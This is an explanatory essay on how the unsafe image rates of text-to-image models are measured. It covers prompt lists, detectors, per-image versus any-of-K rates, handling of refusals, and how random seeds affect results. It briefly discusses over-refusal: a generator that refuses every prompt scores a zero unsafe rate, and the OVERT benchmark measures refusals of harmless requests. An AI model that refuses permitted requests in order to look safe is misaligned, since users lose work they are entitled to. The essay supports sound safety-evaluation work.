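# Estimating how often text-to-image models produce unsafe images, across seeds and sampling settings

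## How an unsafe image rate is measured

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some pictures are pornographic, gory or hateful, occasionally even when the prompt contained no request for such content. To compare models or test a safety measure, researchers usually calculate an unsafe image rate. They generate many images, label each one safe or unsafe, and divide the number of unsafe images by the total. A model produces a different picture each time it runs on the same prompt, so the labels vary from run to run.

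Suppose a researcher runs one prompt sixteen times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random noise the model starts from, and a safety classifier flags three of the sixteen images. The researcher could report that the prompt is unsafe 19% of the time, or simply label it unsafe, since a user who keeps trying will soon get a flagged image. A researcher who ran only one seed would probably have recorded the prompt as safe.

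Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, generated images for 256 prompts with 16 seeds each, using a model trained only on images that a classifier had labeled safe. For 57% of the prompts no seed gave an unsafe image, for 2% every seed did, and for the other 40% the result depended on the seed. The same labels therefore support three unsafe rates, each correct for a different question: about 15.6% of the 4,096 images were unsafe, roughly 43% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image, and 2% of prompts gave only unsafe images.

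### The prompts

Every measurement starts with a list of prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used list, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), along with a method for steering the openly released model Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate images. The researchers first tried sentences from a toxicity benchmark for language models, but got pictures full of random letters because the sentences described nothing visible. So they took prompts from Lexica, a searchable gallery of Stable Diffusion images that keeps the user's prompt with each picture.

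They chose seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They described these with 26 keywords and phrases (their appendix lists only 25), such as "bullying" and "bodily fluids", and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each keyword or phrase. This gave at most 6,500 prompts, of which 4,703 remained after they removed duplicates.

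Lexica's search compares the keyword with the images, not with the prompt's wording, so a prompt entered I2P because at least one image made from it already closely matched a keyword such as "violence". Schramowski and colleagues state that the prompts are likely, but not certain, to produce inappropriate images. I2P is therefore a stress test, and a rate measured on it does not estimate how often an ordinary user of the model would encounter unsafe images.

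An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the I2P prompts as toxic, and its scores correlated only weakly with how often the images were inappropriate. Measuring the unsafe image rate therefore requires generating the images. The prompts are also unevenly spread across topics. "Hate" has one keyword and at most 250 prompts, while each of the other six categories has four keywords and up to 1,000 prompts, so an average over all of I2P gives hate little weight.

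### From a seed to an image

Most current systems are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both kinds can generate an image by following a differential equation from noise to picture, and *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) has a compact version of the flow-matching recipe. In training, one blends a real image x with random noise ε,

x(t) = (1 − t) · x + t · ε,

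so that t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is pure noise. The network learns to predict the velocity ε − x, the direction that leads from picture to noise. To make a new image, one starts at t = 1 with noise alone and follows the predicted velocity backwards to t = 0.

A computer has to do this in steps. In the simplest scheme, Euler's method, which McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, use to introduce the subject, a step of length h is

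x(t − h) = x(t) − h · v(x(t), t, c),

where v is the network's prediction and c is the prompt in numerical form. The rule for taking steps is the sampler. The number of times it calls the model for one image is the step count; Friedrich and colleagues used 50. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe, and some newer models learn by distillation, which means imitating a slower model, to cover the whole path in a few steps or even one. At each step the software usually also exaggerates the pull of the prompt, by an amount called the guidance scale. The user picks the sampler, the step count and the guidance scale, and none of them is random.

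Image generation starts from random noise. If the sampler adds no more noise along the way, the image depends only on the starting noise, the prompt and the settings, so repeating all three should produce the same image. *FlowOpt* (2025) writes this as z_0 = f(z_1, c), where z_1 is the starting noise, c is the prompt and z_0 is the result. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the image, denoted by z, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

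Other samplers are stochastic. They inject fresh noise at every step, so the seed must also fix those later draws for the run to be repeatable. When McAllister and colleagues kept the starting noise constant and injected a small amount along the way, they got pairs of images that mostly shared a layout but had parts moved or swapped. A weapon or a piece of clothing could presumably disappear in the same way.

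According to *Reproducibility*, a guide to Hugging Face's Diffusers software for running text-to-image models, the software uses a new seed each time unless the user sets one, and even the same seed may not give an identical image. One reason is that graphics processors and ordinary processors use different random number generators.

### The detector

Generating ten images for each I2P prompt produces 47,030 images, so a program called a detector normally labels them. Four detectors appear often in this literature, and they detect different things.

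NudeNet, from the developer notai-tech, detects body parts in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a score. Its 18 labels include faces, feet and covered breasts as well as exposed genitalia, so whoever uses it must decide which labels count as unsafe. Two studies that report using "NudeNet" may have run different software, because the name also covers a classifier that sorts whole images into explicit and not explicit. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of image safety classifiers, tested the whole-image classifier.

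Q16 detects inappropriate images in general. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced it as a tool for auditing training datasets. It is named after the sixteenth question on a standard documentation form, which asks whether a dataset holds material that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". Q16 uses CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a common space where their closeness can be measured. The detector compares an image with two learned text vectors, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate, and assigns the label of the nearer one.

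The two vectors come from a collection of photographs that people had rated from immoral to moral on a five-point scale, with an average below 2.5 counting as inappropriate. Q16's designers meant it to flag too much rather than too little, because a person was supposed to review the flagged images. Studies of image generators tend to skip this review and count every flagged image as inappropriate.

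The Stable Diffusion safety checker ships with the model and also uses CLIP. It measures how close an image is to 20 fixed concepts, including "nude" and "sex", and blocks any image within a preset distance of at least one of them.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images as input) of the same name to judge images against a written safety policy. The model returns a rating of safe or unsafe, a category (one of nine by default, from hate to disasters) and a short explanation. Users can edit the policy because it is part of the input. This matters because the same photograph of cannabis can be unsafe under one country's rules and safe under another's.

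Researchers can also combine detectors. For I2P, Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if Q16 flagged it or if NudeNet detected exposed genitalia. They needed both because the photographs used to build Q16 contain almost no explicit nudity, and Q16 detects it poorly.

### The count, and some notation

A study makes K images from each of n prompts. Let Y_ik be 1 if the detector flags image k of prompt i, and 0 otherwise, where i = 1, …, n and k = 1, …, K. The study's raw result is this grid of zeros and ones, and every rate it publishes summarizes the grid.

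Behind each row of the grid stands a quantity that nobody observes directly, the prompt's unsafe probability:

p_i = Pr(Y_ik = 1 | prompt i, settings s, detector D).

The rate p_i is the chance that the detector flags a new image generated from prompt i at fixed settings. With a deterministic sampler, each possible pattern of starting noise produces one image, which the detector either flags or passes, so p_i is the share of noise patterns whose images are flagged, weighted by how likely each pattern is. Each seed selects one pattern. Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of p_i without changing its value.

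The natural estimate of p_i is the share of the K images that are flagged. Schramowski and colleagues estimated it by generating 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion, using "japanese body", "nigerian body" and similar prompts for 50 countries, and NudeNet as the detector. The average share of explicit nudes was 35%, and for Japan it was over 75%, so changing one word of a two-word prompt can more than double p_i.

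The I2P file gives a rougher estimate for each prompt, the percentage of ten Stable Diffusion images that were flagged. It lists separate figures for Q16, NudeNet and the safety checker, along with the seed and guidance scale needed to repeat the run. Prompts with at least half their images flagged are labelled "hard". Because each label is based on only ten images, a new study that selects the "hard" prompts is selecting partly by chance. If the draws are independent, a prompt whose true p_i is 0.4 has a 37% chance of being labelled "hard", and one whose p_i is 0.6 has a 17% chance of missing the label.

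To get from single prompts to a whole model, one averages over prompts, and then it matters which prompts. Friedrich and colleagues define the unsafe rate of a model as

q = Pr(G(y) = 1), with the prompt t drawn from π and the image y drawn from f(· | t),

where π is a distribution of prompts, f is the model and G is the judge, their word for the detector. Prompts and detector each have a symbol here. The sampler, the step count and the guidance scale have none; they sit inside f, where a reader easily forgets them. A rate measured at one guidance scale need not hold at another, and a rate published without its settings is hard to repeat or to compare with anything. All such rates are conditional on the prompts, the settings and the detector together.

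The choice of prompts alone can change the measured rate by a factor of ten. For the model with the filtered training data, Friedrich and colleagues found that 1.2% of images were unsafe on harmless prompts and 18.3% on adversarial prompts, which they chose to elicit harmful content. Their test set is 10% harmless and 90% adversarial, which gives the overall rate they report, 16.6%. With the same model and settings, an even split would have given about 9.8%, and a set with 99% harmless prompts would have given 1.4%. The measured rate also depends on the detector. The 16.6% comes from LlavaGuard, and three other detectors gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3% on the same images.

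## Rates per image and rates per prompt

After fixing the prompts, the settings and the detector, a researcher still has to turn the grid of zeros and ones into a single rate. The three common ways to do this can give rates that differ by a factor of two or more on the same images.

The per-image rate is the share of all images that the detector flags:

R_image = (1 / nK) · Σ_i Σ_k Y_ik.

The rate per image estimates the chance that a single request produces an unsafe image when the prompt is picked at random from the list. This chance is the average of the p_i, where p_i is the chance that a single request with prompt i produces an unsafe image.

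The any-of-K rate is the share of prompts with at least one flagged image among their K:

R_any(K) = (1/n) · Σ_i max_k Y_ik.

The rate per prompt estimates how often a user who generates K images by retrying one prompt will get at least one unsafe image.

The threshold rate is the share of prompts whose unsafe probability reaches some level τ:

R_τ = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[p_i ≥ τ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. It counts the prompts that are reliably bad, which a company might want to block outright. In practice researchers put the flagged share of the prompt's K images in place of p_i, as I2P's "hard" label does with τ = 0.5.

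Papers use different names for these rates. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, call the per-image rate "line-level ASR" (attack success rate) and the any-of-10 rate "prompt-level ASR", although most I2P prompts are not attacks. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which tracks safety across versions of Stable Diffusion, gives each prompt an "unsafe score", the share of its ten images that were flagged. The average of these scores is the per-image rate. *InGuard* (2026) reports a "risk hit ratio" based on one image per prompt. With K = 1, the per-image rate and the any-of-K rate are equal, and the data don't show how consistently a given prompt produces unsafe images.

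The any-of-K rate is also a kind of threshold rate, with the threshold at 1/K, because one flagged image out of K is enough to count a prompt. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests, applied thresholds to refusals instead of unsafe images. To discard prompts that were too mild for its unsafe set, it gave each prompt to the model Chameleon-7B eight times and applied a threshold to the share of refusals. A prompt counted as one the model refuses after a single refusal in eight tries for self-harm (a threshold of 0.125), but only after eight out of eight for illegal activities (a threshold of 1.0).

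### Why an any-of-K rate needs its K

Take one prompt with unsafe probability p. A new image is safe with probability 1 − p. If the K images are independent draws, all of them are safe with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one unsafe image is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

This grows quickly with K:

| p | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
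| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 72.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 76.3% | 94.4% | 99.9% |

A prompt that produces an unsafe image one time in twenty will usually look safe if you generate five images and unsafe if you generate 25. An any-of-K rate therefore means little without its K, and an any-of-5 rate, which some studies of few-step models use, is not comparable to an any-of-10 rate.

The measure came to image generation from work on text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a benchmark for toxic language, inspired I2P. It sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. All five language models it tested scored near or above 50% on prompts that were not themselves toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 2.7% chance of toxicity per continuation would be enough to produce a score of 50%. *Aya Model* (2024), which applies the same measure to a multilingual language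 model, states that it rises with the number of samples.

As K grows, a prompt needs a lower p_i to have an even chance of counting as unsafe. The required p_i is 6.7% for K = 10, 2.7% for K = 25, and 0.7% for K = 100. With enough images, practically every prompt whose p_i is not exactly zero would count as unsafe.

Detector mistakes accumulate in the same way. Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive rate of their combined Q16 and NudeNet detector at roughly 9%. If false alarms hit images independently, 61% of safe prompts would have at least one false alarm in ten images. False alarms presumably cluster on certain prompts, so the true figure should be lower, but an oversensitive detector still inflates an any-of-10 rate more than a per-image rate.

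### Why varied prompts give a lower figure

The formula above is for one prompt. For a list of prompts, the expected any-of-K rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K over the list. Substituting the per-image rate for p in the single-prompt formula gives the same result only if every prompt has the same p_i.

Suppose a quarter of the prompts always give unsafe images and the rest never do. The per-image rate is 25%, and so is the any-of-K rate for every K, because generating more images from a prompt never changes the result. If instead every prompt gave an unsafe image with probability 0.25, the any-of-10 rate would be 94%.

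Most lists fall somewhere between these cases. The general rule follows from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^K, whose second derivative in p is −K(K − 1)(1 − p)^(K−2). This is never positive, so the curve bends downward, and Jensen's inequality gives

average of [1 − (1 − p_i)^K] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^K,

where p̄ is the average of the p_i. In plainer terms, a prompt enters the any-of-K count once, with its first unsafe image. Its second, third and fourth unsafe images raise only the per-image rate. The more the unsafe images pile up on a few prompts (statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation), the further the any-of-K rate falls below the shortcut.

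Xue and colleagues ran I2P with ten images per prompt on two openly released models, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. For FLUX, 24.74% of images were unsafe and 53.97% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image. If every prompt had the same chance of giving an unsafe image, the second figure would have been 1 − 0.7526^10, or about 94%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the rates were 45.71% and 77.79%, and the second would have been 99.8% if every prompt had the same chance.

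The gap is even wider in the 16-seed experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, where 15.6% of images were unsafe. If every prompt had the same chance of producing an unsafe image, about 93% of prompts would have produced at least one across 16 seeds, but roughly 43% did.

### When the two rates disagree

Xue and colleagues mainly wanted to test safety methods, especially their own, SafeDIG, which steers the model's internal activations away from harmful content. They compared it with four existing methods, including SAeUron, which also works on internal activations, and Erasing, which retrains the model to forget a concept. The table below shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from the two rates, is the average number of unsafe images among the ten for prompts that produced at least one.

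| Model and method | Per-image rate | Any-of-10 rate | Unsafe images per affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev, no method | 24.74% | 53.97% | 4.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, SAeUron | 21.02% | 57.31% | 3.7 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, Erasing | 23.05% | 58.47% | 3.9 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, SafeDIG | 11.51% | 38.01% | 3.0 |
| SD 3.5 Large, no method | 45.71% | 77.79% | 5.9 |
| SD 3.5 Large, SAeUron | 39.64% | 84.11% | 4.7 |
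| SD 3.5 Large, Erasing | 35.90% | 64.81% | 5.5 |
| SD 3.5 Large, SafeDIG | 25.69% | 55.36% | 4.6 |

SAeUron lowers the per-image rate on both FLUX and Stable Diffusion but raises the any-of-10 rate on both. Erasing does the same on FLUX but lowers both rates on Stable Diffusion. SafeDIG lowers both rates on both models.

The per-image rate can fall while the any-of-10 rate rises, because the per-image rate is the any-of-10 rate multiplied by the average unsafe share among the affected prompts. For FLUX without any method, that is 0.5397 × 0.458 = 0.2474. With SAeUron, more prompts produce unsafe images, but each affected prompt produces fewer of them on average. Per 1,000 prompts and 10,000 images, there are about 370 fewer unsafe images and about 33 more prompts with at least one.

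The per-image rate and the any-of-10 rate can move in opposite directions. In a made-up example, half the prompts have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0, so the per-image rate is 25% and the any-of-10 rate is 50%. If a safety method lowers p to 0.36 for the bad half but raises it to 0.02 for the clean half, the per-image rate falls to 19% while the any-of-10 rate rises to 59%. The bad prompts contribute little to the change in the any-of-10 rate, because a prompt with p = 0.36 still gives at least one unsafe image in ten about 99% of the time. The any-of-10 rate is very sensitive to changes in nearly clean prompts but barely reflects improvement in very bad ones. Raising p from 0 to 1% adds 9.6 percentage points to a prompt's any-of-10 probability, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.02.

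It isn't clear what happened to the nearly clean prompts. SAeUron may have let unsafe details into a few of their images, or it may have distorted some images so much that Q16 flagged them. These figures also aren't a fair test of SAeUron in general, because Xue and colleagues had to adapt it from an older model architecture.

The choice of rate can also change which model looks safer. On MM-SafetyBench, a set of 1,680 harmful prompts, Xue and colleagues measured a per-image rate of 26.56% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 34.30% for PixArt-XL, another open model. The any-of-10 rates were 66.47% for Stable Diffusion and 61.12% for PixArt-XL. PixArt-XL is therefore less safe for a user who makes one image but safer for a user who makes ten.

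### Estimating the any-of-k rate from K images

A study with ten images per prompt can report more than its any-of-10 rate. It can also estimate the any-of-k rate for every smaller k, which makes it comparable with studies that generated fewer images. If c of a prompt's K images are unsafe, the estimate is

1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where it gives the chance that at least one of k programs written by a model passes its tests.

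There are C(K, k) ways to pick k of the K images, and C(K − c, k) of those picks contain only safe ones. The ratio C(K − c, k) / C(K, k) is the share of picks with no unsafe image, and one minus the ratio is the share with at least one. Each pick is a fair sample of k independent images, so the average over all picks is unbiased. If fewer than k images are safe, every pick contains an unsafe one and the estimate is 1. If k = K, the formula reduces to the any-of-K count.

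If three of a prompt's sixteen images are flagged, the estimate for k = 5 is 1 − C(13, 5)/C(16, 5) = 1 − 1,287/4,368, or 70.5%. Putting the observed share of 3/16 into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − (13/16)^5, or 64.6%.

That alternative is too low on average, again because the curve bends downward. The observed share varies around the true p, and averaging the curve over that variation gives a lower value than the curve has at p. The error can be large when k is close to K. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and ten images, the true any-of-10 probability is 65%, but the plug-in estimate averages 49%, mainly because a third of the time there are no unsafe images and the estimate is zero. The unbiased formula can have slightly higher variance, but removing the bias seems worth it.

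The formula only works for k up to K, so estimating an any-of-25 rate from ten images per prompt requires further assumptions about how the p_i vary. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the formula: the samples must be independent draws from the same prompt, and there should be reasonably many of them relative to k. It also criticizes applying the formula to the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

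With images, one has to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. The equivalent mistake would be to pool all prompts into one large sample. For the FLUX data, this would give about 94% for k = 10, which is the figure if every prompt had the same unsafe rate.

### Expected maximum inappropriateness

Schramowski and colleagues also report a worst-case measure, "expected maximum inappropriateness", which is 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P. It starts from each prompt's flagged share among its ten images. One draws 25 prompts at random, notes the highest share, repeats this many times and averages the results. Xue and colleagues, who use the same measure, draw with replacement and repeat the draw 10,000 times. In symbols it is

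E[ max(u_1, …, u_25) ],

where u_j is the flagged share for the j-th prompt drawn.

A user who generates ten images for each of 25 I2P prompts should expect nearly all the images from the worst prompt to be flagged. The per-image flag rate for the same model was 39%.

The highest of 25 random draws typically falls around the 97th percentile, so the expected maximum mostly reflects the worst few percent of prompts. Violence had the second-highest per-image rate of the seven I2P categories, at 43%, but the lowest expected maximum, at 0.89. Hate had a lower per-image rate, 40%, but a higher expected maximum, 0.97.

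The value also depends on how many prompts are drawn. Schramowski and colleagues plotted it for 10 to 200 prompts with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting. At 200 prompts it was at most 50% for sexual content but almost 100% for shocking images, and they attributed much of this to false positives from Q16. One badly misjudged prompt is enough to raise the maximum, and a larger draw is more likely to contain one. They questioned whether the measure is suitable for large draws and used only 25 prompts in their main results.

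A small K also inflates the worst prompt's estimated rate, because chance then partly determines which prompt looks worst. With K = 10, a prompt with p = 0.85 has a 20% chance of having all ten images flagged, which would give it an estimated rate of 1.00.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, report a measure with the same name and the same number, 25. Their value for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.95, is close to the 0.96 but does not replicate it, because they generated one image per prompt and the formula in their appendix takes the highest score among 25 images. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and blends the outputs of NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool.

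Their main text describes the measure as a proportion of inappropriate images, which would be closer to the original, but their numbers only make sense as scores. With one image per prompt, each prompt's proportion is either 0 or 1, so the highest of 25 would almost always be 1. Their own safety method leaves 21% of images above the cut-off for unsafe, so a random batch of 25 would contain at least one such image 99.7% of the time, yet they report a value of 0.68.

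The 0.96 from Schramowski and colleagues therefore measures how consistently the worst prompt produces unsafe images, while the 0.95 from Han and Lee measures the detectors' confidence that the worst image is unsafe. Because the papers measure different things, the difference between their figures for Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, 0.60 in the original paper and 0.71 in the newer one, is not evidence of a failure to replicate.

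A different measure in *RealToxicityPrompts* inspired the name. It is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts.

### Refusals and blank images

So far every request has produced an image. Commercial generators refuse some prompts and withhold some finished images, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker replaces images it flags with black ones. Suppose that out of N requests, s end with a safe image on the screen, u with an unsafe one, and b with nothing or a blank. There are three defensible rates:

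- u / N, if blocked requests count as safe;
- u / (s + u), if one drops them;
- (u + b) / N, if they count as unsafe.

The unsafe rate can vary greatly depending on how blocked prompts are counted. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results for prompts designed to elicit forbidden images. In the sexual category, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst gave a safe image for 10.4% of prompts, the safety system blocked 89.1%, and an unsafe image would have reached the user for 0.52%. Dropping the blocked prompts raises the unsafe rate from 0.52% to 4.8%. Counting them as unsafe raises it to 89.6%, which is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for the model alone, since some blocked prompts might have produced a harmless image.

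The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts that gave 20 safe images, 172 blocks and one unsafe image. Excluding the blocks would leave 21 prompts, so the resulting rate would also be very noisy.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares a standard mode with a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before generating an image. An automated grader judged which images broke OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI then checked how many of those its filters would have caught. In standard mode, 685 of 3,112 images broke the rules, and the filters missed 27 of them. In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules, and the filters missed 58 of them.

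| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images, as a share of all images | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Missed images, as a share of violating images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed images, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode is three times better, three times worse or about the same, depending on the row of the table. The top row describes the model, the middle row the filters and the bottom row the whole product. OpenAI's headline "safe output" figures of 99.1% and 99.2% correspond to the bottom row and count images caught by the filters as safe. That is reasonable for a product, but the figures aren't comparable with a per-image rate for an open model without a filter.

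Researchers who study the model itself usually avoid the problem by switching the filters off. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) does this for all seven of its models. If a researcher leaves the Stable Diffusion checker on by accident, the detector will label the resulting black squares safe, and the measured unsafe rate will be too low.

A closed commercial model may have no such switch, in which case the type of safeguard matters. *A Safety Report*, which compares several recent models, describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as quietly rewriting risky prompts to produce milder images, and Seedream 4.5 as either blocking a request or letting through something highly toxic. Dropping blocked requests from the calculation would make little difference to the rate for a model that mostly rewrites prompts, but could sharply raise it for one that mostly blocks them.

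Dropping blocked requests is harmless when blocks are rare. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write image prompts, excludes requests that yield no image. Only 5 of its 7,200 prompts were refused, so any sensible way of handling them would give nearly the same results.

Dropping filtered images also complicates any-of-K rates. If a filter blanks six of a prompt's ten images and the researcher drops them, the remaining four can give at most an any-of-4 rate. They are also a biased sample, because the filter removed the images that looked worst. Counting the blanks as safe keeps K at ten and measures how often the product lets at least one unsafe image past its filter in ten tries. A refusal based on the prompt alone, however, can block all ten images together, in which case retrying with a new seed does not help the user.

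Researchers can also exclude prompts from the denominator before an experiment starts. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* sampled 200 prompts from I2P and 200 from another collection, DiffusionDB, considering only prompts whose existing image was already labeled unsafe. *InGuard* points out that the Six-CD benchmark keeps only prompts that have already produced unsafe images, which raises its rates by construction. Neither set can be used to estimate how often prompts in the original collections produce unsafe images, because the selection favored unsafe outcomes.

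Finally, if refusals count as safe, a generator that refuses every prompt has an unsafe rate of zero. A rate calculated this way should therefore be reported with the share of harmless prompts that the generator refuses, which *OVERT* measures.

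## What the random seed controls and how seeds are chosen

An unsafe rate depends partly on which seeds produced the images. The software feeds the seed to a random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers each time it gets the same seed. The first numbers become the starting noise, and Stable Diffusion 1.x uses 16,384 of them for a 512 by 512 pixel image. A stochastic sampler draws its later noise from further along the same sequence. Neighboring seeds such as 0 and 1 give unrelated noise. Training also uses a seed, which Friedrich and colleagues varied separately, but someone using a finished model can choose only the generation seed.

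### What a seed does to the picture

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) tested the effect of switching seeds partway through generating an image. The experiment used seeds 0 and 1 and 40 steps of the DDIM sampler, with the switch made early, midway or late. Each time, the finished image looked the same as if the starting seed had been used throughout. The paper concludes that the starting noise controls the content.

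That may not be very informative, because DDIM in its usual form adds no noise after the start. If the experiment used that form, the second seed could not have affected the image. With a stochastic sampler, the later noise can still alter details, as it did for McAllister and colleagues.

Images made from the same seed also share detectable features, even when their prompts differ. The same researchers generated about 46 million images from 22,512 prompts, using the same 1,024 seeds for every prompt. Half the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and half from SDXL Turbo, which makes an image in a single step. They then trained a classifier to identify an image's seed. It was right 99.99% of the time for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.96% for SDXL Turbo, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

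A classifier can succeed by picking up a faint pattern that no viewer would notice, so this accuracy alone doesn't show that seeds matter for content. Maps of the image regions the classifier relied on were hard to interpret. Visible differences between seeds are better evidence. Some seeds tended to produce grayscale pictures or pictures with borders, whatever the prompt. When the researchers kept the seed and changed only an adjective in the prompt, the object stayed at roughly the same place, size and depth. Seeds also differed in image quality, measured by FID, which is how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better). The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the ranking of seeds was largely the same on a second set of prompts.

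Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, tested whether some seeds produce images that match the prompt more often. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a stated number of objects in various settings. With seed 50, 14 of 16 images were correct, compared with only 3 of 16 with seed 23. The model tended to spread the objects diagonally across the center with seed 50, which gave them room. With seed 23, it squeezed them into small areas, and some failed to appear.

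Those two seeds are illustrations, and a larger test gave a much smaller gap. Li and colleagues made 480 images with each of five seeds, always asking for four objects, and used a vision-language model to count them. The count was correct in 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3% of images. If the seeds were equally accurate, a spread that wide would occur by chance only about once in 8,000 tests. Nearly all of the spread comes from the best seed, and the other four differ by no more than one would expect with 480 images each. When the researchers picked the three best seeds out of 100, accuracy on new counting prompts rose from 37.5% to 43.0%. So the seed does affect accuracy across prompts, but the effect seems to be several percentage points, much smaller than the difference between 14 and 3 out of 16.

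Both studies concern composition and quality, not harm. A seed that favors large central figures might also produce more nudity that a detector can recognize, but neither study tested this.

### A direct test on nudity

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nine methods meant to stop it from producing nudity. They ran each of 200 prompts from the nudity part of the Six-CD benchmark on the benchmark's fixed seed, then on 20 other seeds. A classifier called Open-NSFW2 scored each image from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

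The table shows the original model and four of the methods, all of which alter the model's weights. The last column is calculated from the published counts and is approximate because the preceding column is rounded.

| Model | Unsafe on the fixed seed | Unsafe on 20 other seeds | Unsafe on other seeds, prompts that passed the fixed seed | Unsafe on other seeds, prompts that failed the fixed seed |
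|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% | 88% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% | 89% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% | 49% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% | 48% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% | 63% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a "safety illusion", in which a model passes on one seed and fails on others. This does happen with individual prompts. With UCE, a prompt that passed on the fixed seed still gave an unsafe image a quarter of the time. But across the original model and all nine methods, the overall rates for the fixed seed and the 20 other seeds never differed by much more than five percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. One seed would therefore have been enough to roughly estimate a model's per-image rate.

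The paper's headline figure is that nudity returns in up to 55% of new images. This figure comes from Forget-Me-Not, which hardly works, since 81% of all its images on the 20 other seeds were unsafe. For the more effective ESD and ACE, the corresponding figures are 7% and 4%.

The test can't show how much seeds differ in general, because it compares a single fixed seed with an average over 20. That would require measuring each seed's unsafe rate across many prompts.

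### Ways of assigning seeds

Researchers have to decide which seeds to use with each prompt. They can draw fresh seeds for each prompt, use the same few seeds for all prompts, use one fixed seed throughout, or use the seed stored with each prompt.

The choice matters if seeds have unsafe rates of their own. Suppose one ran a single seed on every prompt in a very long list and recorded the share of unsafe images, then did the same for many other seeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of those shares. If a study uses S different seeds equally often, differences between seeds add an error of about

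σ / √S

to its per-image rate. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula, except that fresh seeds for each prompt make S grow with the list.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of σ for unsafe images. For the counting task, the five seeds that Li and colleagues compared imply a σ of between 4 and 5 percentage points, after subtracting the scatter expected from 480 images per seed. With σ = 5 points and 1,000 prompts, the four schemes compare as follows:

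| Scheme | Different seeds | Error from differences between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh seeds for each prompt | 10,000 | 0.05 points |
| One stored seed for each prompt | 1,000 | 0.16 points |
| The same ten seeds for all prompts | 10 | 1.6 points |
| One fixed seed for all prompts | 1 | 5 points |

A seed that happens to favor nudity affects only one image when every image gets a fresh seed, so its effect averages out. When all prompts share that seed, it shifts their results in the same direction, and adding prompts doesn't reduce the error. A study with one fixed seed and 100,000 prompts would still be off by about 5 points, although its sample size would suggest high precision. A seed's effect also varies by chance from prompt to prompt, but that variation averages out over prompts under all four schemes.

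Two of the benchmarks in this field use the same seeds for every prompt. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made two images per prompt, always with seeds 666 and 2024. These seeds were fixed while the prompt list was being built, to "mitigate the randomness" of the models. Fixing a seed makes a result repeatable but not more representative, because images still vary between seeds and the study can't measure that variation.

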